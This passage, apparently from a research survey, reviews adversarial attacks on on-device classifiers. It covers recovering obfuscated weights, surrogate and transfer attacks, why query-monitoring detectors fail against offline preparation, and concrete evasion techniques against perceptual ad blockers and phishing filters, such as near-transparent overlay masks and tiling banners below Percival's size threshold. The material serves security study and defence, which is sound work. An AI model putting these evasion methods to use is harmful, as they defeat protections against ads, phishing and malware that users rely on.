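2. The GPU multiplies the input by the disguised vectors, which takes about n² multiplications.
3. The TEE divides each of the n results by the right secret number and puts them back in order, which takes only about n steps.

A stronger disguise would mix all the vectors together, but the TEE would then generally need about n² multiplications to recover the results, as many as it handed to the GPU. Designers who need speed therefore tend to use weak disguises. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) notes that fast schemes commonly rely on scaling, shuffling and simple masks for this reason.

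An attack called ArrowMatch works against models whose weight vectors have been disguised by scaling and shuffling. Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, and shuffling the vectors changes neither. Developers often build a private model by training a public one a little further, which leaves most weight vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as before. ArrowMatch matches the disguised vectors to those of the public model by direction, then recovers the private weights.

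The ArrowMatch researchers proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which adds a secret mask to the vectors so that their directions change too. Huang and colleagues report that it adds 46 per cent to the running time of a comparable system without obfuscation. However, all the vectors in a layer share the same mask, and in August 2026 *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* used the resulting pattern to break ArrowCloak.

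A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presented a systematic attack on this whole family of obfuscation methods and two new operations meant to fix the weaknesses. These are only a few months old, so other researchers have had little time to attack them.

Another shortcut speeds up preparing the noise that some systems use to hide data or check the GPU's work. For a linear layer F, F(a·m₁ + b·m₂) = a·F(m₁) + b·F(m₂), so the TEE can store a few noise patterns with their outputs and mix new ones from them without running the layer again. This is faster, but it again makes the secret simpler, because all the noise comes from the same few patterns. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports weaknesses in systems that prepare their noise in advance.

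The evidence against partial protection comes mainly from language models. It should also apply to an image classifier if its developer started from a public model and used the same light disguises for the weights, but an attack that breaks one scheme does not necessarily break another. Running the whole model in a TEE avoids these attacks because no disguised weights are placed on the GPU, where an attacker could read them.

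### Attacking a similar model

Even a perfect trusted execution environment (TEE) hides a classifier's weights but not its decisions. An ad blocker has to remove the ad from the screen, and a nudity filter has to blur the picture, so an attacker with the software can always see what the classifier decided. The attacker can use those decisions directly or prepare the attack on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, which is when an adversarial example made for one model also works against another.

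Transfer works because models trained for the same task tend to respond to similar features. Let g be the target's gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, and s the surrogate's. Under an l∞ budget, the attacker sets each δᵢ to ε with the sign of sᵢ. The target's loss then changes by roughly ε(g₁·sign(s₁) + … + gₙ·sign(sₙ)). Entries where the two gradients have the same sign raise the loss, and the others lower it. If 60 per cent of the signs agree and the entries of g are similar in size, the attack has a fifth of the effect it would have with the true gradient, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attacker can compensate with a larger ε, as long as the change remains acceptable to people.

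Attackers can use the public models that developers adapt for their apps as surrogates. Huang and Chen's Smart App Attack (2022) did this and succeeded on 38 of the 53 Android apps it targeted, as Huang and colleagues report. This is good evidence that an attacker can manage without the target's own gradients. However, a developer who really kept the model secret would have blocked the method's first step, which is to extract the app's model and find out which public model it came from.

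An attacker who cannot read the model at all can train a surrogate on its outputs. Ren and colleagues tried this with a smile detector in an Android app. They collected the detector's outputs on photographs of faces, trained a surrogate to imitate them and attacked the surrogate with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. With 3,000 photographs, 11 per cent of the attacks also fooled the original detector, and with 24,000, 42 per cent did. The attack succeeded on the surrogates only 50 to 74 per cent of the time, so a stronger method might have done better.

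Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Cao, Li and colleagues (2024), in which attacks using surrogate models succeeded an average of 66.60 per cent of the time across ten real apps. Training such a surrogate takes thousands of queries, but nobody limits queries on the attacker's own phone.

Developers sometimes give attackers a surrogate model by releasing the same app on another system. Huang and colleagues describe work by Hu and colleagues that prepared attacks on iPhone apps using their Android versions. Hiding a model well on one system gives little protection if a similar model is exposed on another.

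Surrogates are still less effective than converted copies. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, surrogates never fooled a target more than about 41 per cent of the time, even at a budget where the converted copies almost always succeeded. This limit helps the defender less against a phisher, who needs only one page to pass, than against an ad network that wants every ad to get through.

### What secrecy buys

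Most methods of hiding a model are meant to stop theft. A company may charge $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence to its face-recognition software, according to Sun and colleagues, so it has good reason to make stolen copies useless. NNSplitter, for instance, keeps 0.002 per cent of a model's weights in trusted hardware, and the rest of the model is only 10 per cent accurate without them. This stops a competitor from using the stolen part as it is, but someone who wants to fool the classifier can still run the complete model on a phone and train a surrogate on its outputs.

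The research literature has the same emphasis. In the May 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 27 of the 44 defence papers address theft of intellectual property. Six of the 17 attack papers concern adversarial attacks, and the reviewers filed a seventh, REOM, under theft. Ten earlier surveys would account for the rest of the 71 works.

The review lists no defences against adversarial attacks, but its search terms and categories would have left some out. The reviewers searched for phrases such as "on-device inference" and "mobile AI", so they would have missed defences developed for classifiers in general. They also assigned each paper to a main category, and counted one system, FakeNN, under theft although they describe it as meant to combat adversarial attacks too. Huang and colleagues list three obfuscation systems as defences against adversarial attacks. These systems make gradients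 harder to obtain, but none makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input.

Hiding the model makes an attack harder. Ren and colleagues' tool failed on more than half of the apps with encrypted models, and an attacker who has to use a surrogate model instead generally needs larger changes to the input or more attempts. Encryption and obfuscation add little time per input, and they may be enough to deter an attacker who could make the same money more easily elsewhere.

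Hiding the model protects every user with the same secret, so one skilled attacker has to recover the model only once. Secrecy therefore helps most when the developer replaces the model before an attacker has finished recovering it. If the model stays the same for months, any attacker with enough to gain from the initial work can be expected to obtain it. Zhou and colleagues accordingly urge developers to test on-device models with white-box attacks, even when the format they ship cannot compute gradients.

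## Preparing an attack offline against a classifier that must answer at once

The argument's second and third premises are that the attacker can spend days preparing one attack offline, and that the classifier has a fraction of a second to answer on the user's own hardware. Much of the value of having the model comes from what the attacker can do with it during those days.

An attacker with a copy of the model can take as many gradient steps as the attack needs, restart projected gradient descent (PGD) from new random points when it stalls, and discard failed attempts. The attacker can also test the attack on the exact model that users run. A web page that evades the classifier on the attacker's computer should also evade it on users' computers, unless something such as the window size differs.

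The defender works under much tighter time limits. Tramèr and colleagues timed several ad-blocking methods on a desktop computer. A text reader that looks for the word "AdChoices", which appears on many ads, took 100 milliseconds per image. This added up to 14 seconds on some pages, and the ad blocker that includes the reader leaves it off by default. The researchers' own model for full-page screenshots processed 1.5 per second. Faster computers are now available to both defenders and attackers.

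### Why monitoring queries does not help

When a classifier runs on a server, its owner can watch for people who are searching for adversarial examples. An attacker who sees only the labels has to send the server many slightly different versions of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for this pattern:

1. A small neural network turns each query into a short list of numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists.
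2. The server compares each new list with the earlier ones from the same account and averages the distance to the 50 nearest.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the server raises an alarm, clears the history and can close the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary pictures would trigger it.

The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 images. An attack that estimates gradients from labels needed an average of 325,200 queries to produce one adversarial example and set off 6,377 alarms. Another attack, which follows the boundary between two classes, needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. The detector compares each query with 50 earlier ones and starts over after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries. Both attacks triggered it at about that rate. They eventually succeeded, but an attacker who lost an account at every alarm would have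 needed at least hundreds of accounts.

*Blacklight* (2020) points out that the original detector flags only a small share of an attack's queries, which leaves it open to a persistent attacker with many accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a stateful defence can detect at a given rate of false alarms. *AdvQDet* (2024) presents a newer detector, also for attacks that query a remote model.

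None of these detectors would detect an attacker preparing an attack on an on-device classifier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is not feasible against an attacker with white-box access, because the defender cannot observe offline computation. A developer could build the detector into the app, but the attacker could erase its query history or run the model outside the app. A victim's device receives only the finished attack, so a detector there would have no earlier queries to compare it with.

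### A worked example with a linear score

A simple model shows why a deliberate search does so much better than chance. Suppose a classifier shrinks a screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels, as Chrome's phishing classifier does. With three colour values per pixel, it has 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 inputs. Suppose its score is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and it flags any page scoring above 0.5. The attacker may change each input by at most 2/255, about 0.0078.

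An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change then reduces the score, and the total reduction is

6,912 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.54.

A page that scored 0.95 now scores 0.41, and the classifier no longer flags it.

Now suppose the attacker changes each input by the same amount but chooses the direction at random. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical size of what is left (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

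√6,912 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.0065.

The aligned change is about 83 times as large (√6,912). To get the same page below 0.5 by luck, the attacker would need a random result 69 standard deviations from the average, which no feasible number of attempts would produce. A developer who tests the classifier with random noise would therefore learn almost nothing about this attack.

An attacker who cannot read the weights, for example because the model is obfuscated, can find every sign by changing one input at a time. This takes 6,913 runs, or less than 12 minutes at a tenth of a second per run.

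Unlike a weighted sum, a deep network has a gradient that changes with the input. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence of how much this matters. The paper reports PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with steps of 2/255 and an l∞ budget of 0.03. When the attack started from the unaltered pictures, the network's accuracy fell to 71.66 per cent after one step, 40.87 per cent after two, 19 per cent after three, 9.56 per cent after four and zero after 20.

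If the score were linear, four steps would exhaust the budget, because 4 × 2/255 is slightly more than 0.03, and further steps would change nothing. In this network, the later steps removed the remaining 9.56 per cent. A linear score therefore approximates the network quite well for small input changes, but the attacker gains by recomputing the gradient along the way. The network had no defence, so the example is less informative about networks trained to resist PGD, which lose accuracy more slowly.

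### One computation for many inputs

In the linear example, the best change to each pixel depends only on the sign of its weight, so the same pattern lowers the score of every page by about 0.54 (slightly less if some pixels are already fully black or white). This is the simplest case of a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the classifier when added to most inputs.

The gradients of a deep network differ from one input to another, so the attacker looks for a change δ that works well on average. The attacker collects sample inputs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾ and tries to maximise the total of the loss L,

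L(x⁽¹⁾ + δ) + … + L(x⁽ᵐ⁾ + δ).

The procedure is PGD, except that at each step the attacker adds the same δ to every sample, computes the gradient for each, and moves δ in the direction of the average gradient. Averaging keeps the parts of the gradients that agree and cancels those that disagree. The attacker then tests δ on inputs that were not used to compute it.

Guesmi and colleagues found that the gradients have a shared part. They computed a separate perturbation for each of many images of one class, all aimed at the same wrong class. In all three datasets tested, these perturbations resembled each other more than they resembled perturbations for other pairs of classes. A universal perturbation can use only what the inputs have in common, so it generally succeeds less often than one made for a particular input.

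The attacker can use a similar method when they do not know how the input will be altered before it reaches the classifier. They list the possible alterations, such as a shift, resizing, compression or different neighbouring content, and treat each as a transformation T. They then choose δ to maximise the average of L(T(x + δ)) over random choices of T. A δ that succeeds only at one exact position has a low average, so the optimisation tends to find one that works across the whole range.

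Tramèr and colleagues combined the two methods because neither publishers nor ad networks control a whole page. They computed perturbations on 200 screenshots of news sites and tested them on 20 screenshots of other sites with other ads. One nearly transparent mask kept their model from detecting any ad in the test set. They also point out that a web page can read the visitor's browser type and window size. A publisher could therefore prepare several perturbations and send each visitor the one that fits, so that each perturbation has to work for fewer browsers and window sizes.

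This generality requires computing time. At 1.5 screenshots a second, running the model once on 200 screenshots takes a little over two minutes. If computing a gradient takes three times as long as running the model, 100 passes through the set would take about 11 hours on the same desktop processor. An attacker can run this overnight and only has to do it once.

### The cost per view

Miao, Feng and colleagues, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), needed an average of 10.7 minutes on an ordinary processor to alter a phishing page so that Chrome's image classifier missed it. They call this a "one-time off-line effort". If 10,000 people open the page, the preparation time is about 0.06 seconds per view.

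The defender has to run the classifier on every page users open, and almost all of those pages are harmless. Let c be the time the classifier takes per page and p the share of page views that are attacks. The defender then uses c/p seconds of computation for each attack a user encounters, or 1,000 seconds if c is 0.1 seconds and one view in 10,000 is an attack. Doubling the attacker's effort adds 0.06 seconds per view, whereas doubling the defender's makes every user wait another 0.1 seconds on every page.

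This calculation leaves out the work of extracting the model and developing the method, which takes skilled people far longer than 10.7 minutes. A phishing page may also have fewer visitors. With only 100 views, the attacker needs 6.4 seconds of computation per view, which is still worthwhile if one victim in a thousand hands over a bank password. The defender's 1,000 seconds are spread over thousands of devices that may have processor time to spare, so the latency budget limits the defender more than the total computation does. The classifier cannot use the time left over from 9,999 harmless pages to examine the one malicious page.

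### When the attacker must also work in real time

Some attackers don't know the input in advance. Guesmi and colleagues describe an attacker who hears the start of a spoken command to a voice assistant, predicts the rest, and computes noise that makes the assistant carry out a different command. A caller with a cloned voice has a similar problem. Such attackers can prepare a universal perturbation beforehand, or compute a tailored one on the spot and risk finishing too late.

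ROOM combines the two approaches. Before the attack, it computes perturbations for a set of sample images and picks the one most similar to the others. When the real input arrives, PGD starts from that perturbation instead of from random noise. The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy after different numbers of steps; lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Starting point | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 20 steps |
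|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 62.1% | 32.28% | 15.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Pattern prepared offline | 48.81% | 26.53% | 13.1% | 6.74% | 0% |

The prepared pattern helps most when there is time for only one step, and makes little difference by the fourth. Guesmi and colleagues also report a much larger gain in speed. On CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time while processing 200 pictures a second, whereas ordinary PGD reached that success rate only at 1.4 pictures a second. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where both versions pass 60 per cent at the second step, so the step counts are probably a better guide to the benefit.

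An attacker working live loses much of the time advantage of preparing offline, because each gradient step takes longer than one run of the classifier and the attacker has to fit in several before the input arrives. The attacker may still have better hardware than the victim's phone. The experiments used a data-centre graphics card, assumed white-box access and tested still pictures rather than speech. For on-device classifiers, live attacks matter mainly for phone calls and other live streams, since attackers can prepare web pages, ads and messages in advance.

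### Whether the defender can change the model

The best reply to the argument that offline time favors the attacker is that a prepared attack is fitted to a particular model. If the developer replaces the model, or gives different devices different models, an attack that worked in testing may fail on a victim's device. Several recent experiments measure how effective attacks remain against a different model.

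Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika, the file-type model used by Gmail, from a different random start. Changing ten bytes of a file had fooled the original model 90 per cent of the time, but an attack prepared on one version of the model fooled another only 35 per cent of the time. *TRAP* (2026) tested printed patterns that mislead robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The attack's success rate fell from 48 to 18 per cent between two versions of one model that differed in their final training, and from 33 to 9 per cent when another model also received data about the robot's position.

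*Beyond Crash* (2026) found no such drop for patterns that make a self-driving system steer wrongly. It simulated a software update by preparing the pattern on one driving model and testing it on two others with somewhat different structures. The pattern succeeded 100 per cent of the time on one measure, and on another it did about as well as an attack with full knowledge of the model. All the models used the same type of network to process the camera image, which may explain why the attack still worked.

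An update sometimes stops more than half of the attacks prepared for the previous version, but attackers can prepare for updates. Nasr and colleagues trained several versions of Magika and searched for changes that fooled all of them. As they added versions, their success rate against a version left out of the search approached that of a direct attack. Changing which bytes of the file the model reads gave more protection, but an attacker with up to 4,096 trained variants still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. An attacker can read this setting directly from an app, so changing it would protect an on-device model even less.

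*Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well attacks survive updates to a classifier. The network first recognised ten classes, and each update added ten more until it recognised 100. Each attack was a universal perturbation meant to make any picture count as one chosen class. One recent attack kept its success rate above 20 per cent for no more than 30 added classes. The paper also presents an attack designed to survive updates, which uses a public model that links pictures with words to make the perturbation resemble the chosen class in general. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time on average across all versions of the model, against 32 per cent for the best earlier attack. On larger pictures the figures were 30 and 21 per cent.

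The new attack's results depended heavily on how the developer updated the network. The attack averaged 85 per cent on CIFAR-100 when each version learned partly by imitating the one before. It averaged only 9 per cent when the developer simply trained the network on the new classes, but that also reduced the network's ordinary accuracy to 26 per cent. An update that preserves the old model's abilities may also preserve its weaknesses.

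These results probably understate how long evasion lasts. Forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error, and Liu and colleagues left out the easier attacks because a large enough perturbation would mislead the updated models anyway. Typical updates to an ad blocker or phishing detector are also smaller than a tenfold increase in the number of classes. However, the attacker had the advantage of a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one for such pictures, and knew the names of all the classes the network would later learn.

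Developers can also retrain on the attacks themselves. Miao and colleagues retrained Chrome's classifier on 50 of their 135 altered phishing pages, and it then detected all of the other 85. But they had made those 85 pages for the old model and did not repeat the attack on the new one, so the result shows that retraining can stop attacks already in circulation, but not how hard it would be to make new ones. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes two further difficulties. Training a model to resist a new attack may weaken its resistance to earlier ones. Resisting them all may also require more capacity, and small on-device models have little to spare.

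Giving different devices different models forces the attacker to fool several at once. If there were 20 versions and preparation time grew in proportion, 10.7 minutes would become about three and a half hours, or 1.3 seconds per view over 10,000 views. It would be harder to find one change that fools every version and is still acceptable to people. But even very different methods can share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues found that some altered logos fooled both a neural text reader and an older image-matching algorithm, although they had designed each logo to fool only one of them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 network structures and found that attacks prepared on models trained to resist adversarial examples transferred better to other models. An attacker could therefore use a robust model from one kind of phone to prepare attacks on the others.

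A secret that differs between devices might work better. Nasr and colleagues developed a defence for Gmail that scrambles the input with one round of AES, a standard cipher, before it reaches the model. This takes less than a microsecond, and an attacker who trained 512 models with other keys gained little. A single key shared by every copy of an app would not stay secret, but a developer could give groups of devices different keys, each with a model trained for it, so that a key taken from one phone would not reveal the other groups' keys. Nasr and colleagues tested only a single secret key on a server, so their results don't show how well the defence would resist an attacker who had collected several keys. They suspect the method works because file types differ so much from one another, and they are unsure whether it would suit harder tasks.

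How much an ordinary model update helps depends on whether the attacker can respond. A phisher or publisher can recompute a page for the new model in minutes and replace the old page. Updates help more against attacks that nobody can change after release, such as a message already sent or a pattern already printed, and against people who reuse someone else's attack without knowing how to rebuild it.

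## Attacks on ad blockers that look at the page

A perceptual ad blocker recognises ads by their appearance. Tramèr and colleagues tested seven visual classifiers that such a program could use, and fooled them all with changes that readers would barely notice. They base their conclusion about the worst threat model largely on these experiments, which also show that some designs expose much more to attack than others.

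### Why ad blockers turned to appearance

Most ad blockers use filter lists maintained by volunteers. A typical rule matches the web address an ad comes from or the HTML code around it. A publisher can defeat the rule by changing the address or the code, without changing what readers see. Facebook repeatedly rewrote the code behind the word "Sponsored" on its ads. It also hid copies of the label in ordinary posts, so that ad blockers would remove those posts too and spoil the site for their users.

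The look of an ad seemed harder to change. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission require ads to be recognisable, and many ad networks add a small logo called AdChoices. The share of ads with this logo on the 500 most popular websites rose from 10 to 60 per cent in five years. An ad network that removed such marks could break the rules, and one that disguised its ads might sell less.

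Researchers at Princeton released the first perceptual ad blocker, Ad-Highlighter, in 2017. According to Vice's *Researchers defeat most powerful ad blockers, declare a new arms race*, it was supposed to be the "superweapon" that would end the contest with advertisers. In June 2018 eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, announced Sentinel, a neural network that finds ads in screenshots. According to eyeo's *Adblock Plus Re-Invents Ad-Blocking Future Through People-Powered Artificial Intelligence*, its engineers developed Sentinel in response to software that restores blocked ads. Woolford (2018), in *Sentinel is Online*, asked users to train it by sending in pictures of their Facebook feeds.

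Even when nobody attacks it, visual detection doesn't reduce data use and protects users less from tracking and malicious ads than a filter list does, because the browser has to download an ad before a classifier can examine it.

### By element, by frame or by whole page

Perceptual ad blockers differ in how they divide up a page before classifying it:

- Ad-Highlighter works by element. It goes through the page's HTML, checks each image for the AdChoices logo and hides the ad that the logo belongs to.
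- Percival works by frame. It classifies each picture separately, just before the browser draws it.
- Sentinel works on the whole page. It takes a screenshot and marks a rectangle around everything it classifies as an ad.

An ad blocker that examines a page element by element is vulnerable to the same code tricks that defeat filter lists. Many websites store several logos in one image file and display only part of it. Ad-Highlighter examines the whole file, so it missed two such logos on cnn.com, although the site probably combined them only to load faster. Other sites build one logo from several pieces. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that an ad blocker can escape this arms race over page code only by classifying the pixels that the reader sees. Its security then depends on how well the classifier resists adversarial examples.

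*Percival* (Din, Tigas and colleagues, 2019) builds its classifier into the part of the browser that turns image files into pixels. The classifier shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and runs a neural network of only 1.76 MB. On 6,930 images from news sites, its output matched labels based on EasyList, the most popular filter list, 96.76 per cent of the time. It did worse on Facebook, where over 35 days of ordinary browsing it missed 106 of 354 ads and hid 68 of 1,830 pictures that were not ads. Most of the ads it missed were in the news feed, where they resemble ordinary posts.

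### The seven classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues collected test data from ten popular news sites: 864 small images, 41 of them AdChoices logos; 59 frames (separate areas that a page reserves for ads, videos and the like), 39 of them ads; and 20 screenshots showing 30 ads. Since eyeo had not released Sentinel, they trained their own whole-page model with the same type of network, YOLOv3. They trained a second YOLOv3 network to find the AdChoices logo in frames. To keep the test fair, the people who built these two models did not communicate with those who designed the attacks.

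The table shows how each classifier performed on ordinary content and how often the attack then made it miss its target.

| Classifier | Target | False positives | False negatives | Change allowed | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | AdChoices logo | 3 of 824 | 3 of 41 | Up to 3 transparent rows or columns | 100% |
| SIFT | Logo with text | 2 of 824 | 0 of 17 | l2 ≤ 1.5 | 100% |
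| Text reader | Logo with text | 0 of 824 | 1 of 17 | l2 ≤ 2.0 | 100% |
| Logo detector | Logo in a frame | 0 of 20 | 5 of 29 | l∞ ≤ 4/255 | 100% |
| Ad-image classifier | Ad in a frame | 0 of 20 | 21 of 39 | l∞ ≤ 2/255 | 100% |
| Percival | Large ad in a frame | 2 of 7 | 3 of 33 | l∞ ≤ 2/255 | 100% |
| Whole-page model | Ad in a screenshot | 2 in total | 6 of 30 | Three different attacks | 95–100% |

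The perturbation budgets are small. An l2 norm of 1.5, spread over the whole logo, is a smaller change than turning one black pixel white. The frame classifiers failed when no colour value changed by more than 2/255 or 4/255, at most half the usual benchmark budget.

The test sets are small too. An attack that worked on only 86 per cent of pages would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on 20 out of 20. The results are strong evidence that every classifier is easy to fool, but the samples are too small to distinguish a perfect attack from one that fails on one page in ten. The error rates on ordinary content are even less certain. The paper's text reports no false positives for the frame classifiers, yet Percival wrongly flagged two of the seven harmless frames it examined. Each type of classifier was also tested on different data, so the figures don't show which is the most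 accurate.

### Attacks on logos and single pictures

Average hashing shrinks an image to a fixed size and produces a short code that records whether each pixel is brighter than the average. Slight noise rarely changes the code, so the usual perturbations fail. But adding a few transparent rows or columns along the logo's edge shifts it relative to the grid and changes the code, without changing how the logo looks on top of the ad. False triggers are also easy to make. Fading a logo until it almost disappears does not alter which pixels are brighter than average, so the faint copy still matches.

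SIFT, an older image-matching algorithm, finds distinctive points such as corners, describes each with a list of numbers, and compares these lists with those of a stored logo. If d₁ is the distance from a point's list to the most similar list in the logo and d₂ is the distance to the next most similar, the point counts as a match when d₁/d₂ is small enough, meaning that one logo point fits much better than any other. The attack adds up d₂/d₁ over all the matching points and searches for a change to the image that lowers the total, so that points stop matching until SIFT no longer recognises the logo. SIFT has no learned weights and its gradient is hard to compute, so Tramèr and colleagues tried many small changes to the image to estimate which direction would lower the total.

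Attacking the frame classifiers required no new method. An ad network can use projected gradient descent to alter its own ad, then publish the result. The researchers tested this on a page in Percival's modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Percival blocked two unaltered ads but displayed the altered one. It also blocked two plain boxes designed to be mistaken for ads.

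### One mask for every page

Evading the whole-page model is harder because no attacker supplies the whole screenshot. The publisher got around this by laying an almost transparent image over everything, including the ads. The page's style rules let clicks pass through this mask, so links and buttons still work. To make the mask fit any window, Tramèr and colleagues computed a tile of about 20 KB and repeated it across the page.

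The mask is 99 per cent transparent. If a page pixel has the value x and the mask has the value m, the screen shows 0.99x + 0.01m. The pixel changes by 0.01(m − x), which is at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Readers would hardly see the change, but the publisher controls its direction at nearly every pixel.

YOLOv3 proposes 10,647 rectangles for each screenshot and gives each a confidence score c. The ad blocker keeps those that score above a threshold τ, here 0.5. To hide every ad, the attacker has to push all the scores below τ, preferably by some margin κ. The loss for one screenshot is

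max(c₁ − (τ − κ), 0) + max(c₂ − (τ − κ), 0) + …, summed over all the rectangles.

The loss counts only rectangles that still score too high, so it falls to zero once none remain. The researchers computed the mask, a universal perturbation, to lower the total loss over many screenshots at once. It also hid ads on websites they had not used to compute it, so any publisher could copy the file.

An ad blocker might learn to recognise and remove such overlays, so the researchers also tried a less conspicuous attack on the BBC's sports pages. They altered only a strip of white background, 40 by 1,020 pixels, below the ad. With changes of at most 3/255, the model missed the ad every time. The attack worked because the model relied mainly on the layout around an ad, and much less on the ad itself.

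The model's reliance on page layout also made attacks harder for ad networks. Tramèr and colleagues describe a single perturbation for all ads on all websites as hard to make, and settled for one that works across all the ads a network serves on the BBC's pages. They report a success rate of 95 per cent in their summary of results and 100 per cent in the text. They used 20 test screenshots, so one failure would account for the difference. The real Sentinel might have behaved differently, since eyeo trained it on Facebook, where layout is less useful for identifying ads.

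### Detecting the ad blocker

A publisher can use the same method in reverse, raising the scores to make a decoy that reveals an ad blocker. Tramèr and colleagues made a page footer that triggered the whole-page model on 19 of 20 test pages, including while the user scrolled. A version hidden in the BBC's page header worked on all the BBC test pages.

How much this matters depends on how the ad blocker is built. Perceptual ad blockers don't interfere with the requests a browser sends, so the publisher's server cannot detect them. But removing an element changes the page's code, which a script can detect. A browser with its own ad blocker could leave the code unchanged and not draw the ad. Most ad blockers are extensions, which can't do this. An extension can try to hide the change by replacing the functions the publisher's script uses to inspect the page, but the researchers describe several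 ways for the script to detect the replacement.

False triggers therefore do less harm in an ad blocker built into the browser than assumed in the five-premise argument. They can still hide harmless content, which is a problem for the user even if the publisher never finds out.

### Hiding someone else's post

Browsers are designed to stop content from one source interfering with content from another. An ad blocker can alter anything on any page, so someone who controls its decisions can get around this protection. To make one Facebook user's picture hide another user's post, Tramèr and colleagues chose a rectangle covering the victim's post and adjusted the attacker's picture until the model assigned high confidence to the rectangle containing an ad.

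YOLOv3 allows this because it uses the entire screenshot to place each rectangle, regardless of who owns which part of the page. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the weakness exists by demonstrating the attack on a mock screenshot of Facebook, but their test doesn't show how often the attack would work in real feeds, where the attacker can't be sure which posts will appear next to the picture.

Ad-Highlighter had a similar weakness that involved no machine learning. To check whether a "Sponsored" label was genuine, it clicked the link and looked at where it led. Anyone could post a link to a page titled "Sponsored", and Ad-Highlighter would click it in every user's browser. An attacker could use this to flood a website with traffic or generate false clicks on ads. The researchers' test of this attack on Facebook failed, but only because Facebook happens to route links through an intermediate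 page that Ad-Highlighter did not follow.

### Radio ads

AdblockRadio, a radio ad blocker that Tramèr and colleagues also attacked, turns down the volume or changes station when it detects an ad. It converts the sound into numbers that describe its frequencies, and a small neural network classifies them. Every step is differentiable, so the researchers could compute gradients back to the raw sound.

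The altered ad that evaded AdblockRadio had a signal-to-noise ratio of 37 decibels, meaning the ad carried about 5,000 times as much power as the added noise. The researchers tested only the program's demonstration podcast, so the result shows that evasion is possible but not how reliable it is. Unlike a website, a radio station cannot run a script on the listener's device, so it cannot find out whether a decoy worked, and it gains only from evasion. Listeners also cannot rely on filter lists, because the ads and the programme arrive in a single stream.

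### How long the classifiers took

On a desktop computer with a four-core processor, average hashing and SIFT processed all the images on a page in less than four seconds. The frame classifiers took between one and seven seconds per page. The whole-page model took less than a second because it processes the entire page in a single run, regardless of the number of images, but this also exposes it to hijacking.

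Percival's smaller network is much faster. It takes 11 milliseconds per image and can process several images in parallel. In tests on 5,000 popular web addresses, Din and colleagues found that Percival added 178 milliseconds, or 4.55 per cent, to the median time for displaying a page in Chromium. Tramèr and colleagues quote this as an overhead of less than 200 milliseconds. In Brave, which already blocks ads with filter lists, Percival added 282 milliseconds, or 19.07 per cent.

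The browser can also draw images first and classify them in the background. On a test page with 100 images, this cut the delay from 120 to 6 milliseconds in Chromium and from 140 to 3 in Brave. The user may briefly see an ad before it disappears.

Some of Percival's speed comes from ignoring pictures smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. An ad network could cut a standard banner of 300 by 250 pixels into 12 tiles, each 75 pixels wide and about 83 high, and Percival would examine none of them. Percival also lets through anything that a script draws pixel by pixel. Neither trick requires knowing the model's weights. Din and colleagues suggest classifying small pictures in the background, which would stop the first trick but require more computation.

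### The case against existing defences

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no defence known at the time would protect a perceptual ad blocker. Part of their argument still holds because it follows from the ad blocker's situation, in which the attacker has the code and merely detecting that someone has tampered with a picture doesn't help.

The rest describes the state of research in 2019:

- Attackers had broken many published defences. Those that survived assumed a restricted attacker, for instance one limited to small l∞ changes.
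- Adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on adversarial examples, failed against kinds of perturbation that the training had not included.
- Resisting false triggers was harder still, because a decoy can be almost any picture and need not resemble an ad.
- Random choices in the classifier, or several classifiers together, had not stopped attackers who took them into account.
- The most promising new defences dealt with black-box attacks or with objects in front of a camera, and an ad blocker faces neither restriction.

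Tramèr and colleagues did not train a robust ad classifier and attack it, so their study doesn't show how much accuracy such a classifier would lose or how much extra time it would need. They predicted that ad blockers would start at a disadvantage for as long as good defences remained elusive. The first version of their paper, in 2018, made a stronger claim. Vice quotes it as predicting an arms race that "overwhelmingly favors publishers and ad-networks", whereas the published paper says that the new arms race "likely disfavors ad-blockers".

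### The reply from Percival's developers

Din and colleagues accept that attackers can inspect their model, but argue that it is small enough to replace often. To test this, they trained a network of a different type on the same data. Training took nine minutes on a data-centre graphics card, and the new network correctly classified every adversarial picture that Tramèr and colleagues had made for Percival. An update would be 1.7 MB, about half the size of an average web page. They concede that an attacker might find pictures that fool many models, but say that frequent updates would make evasion harder.

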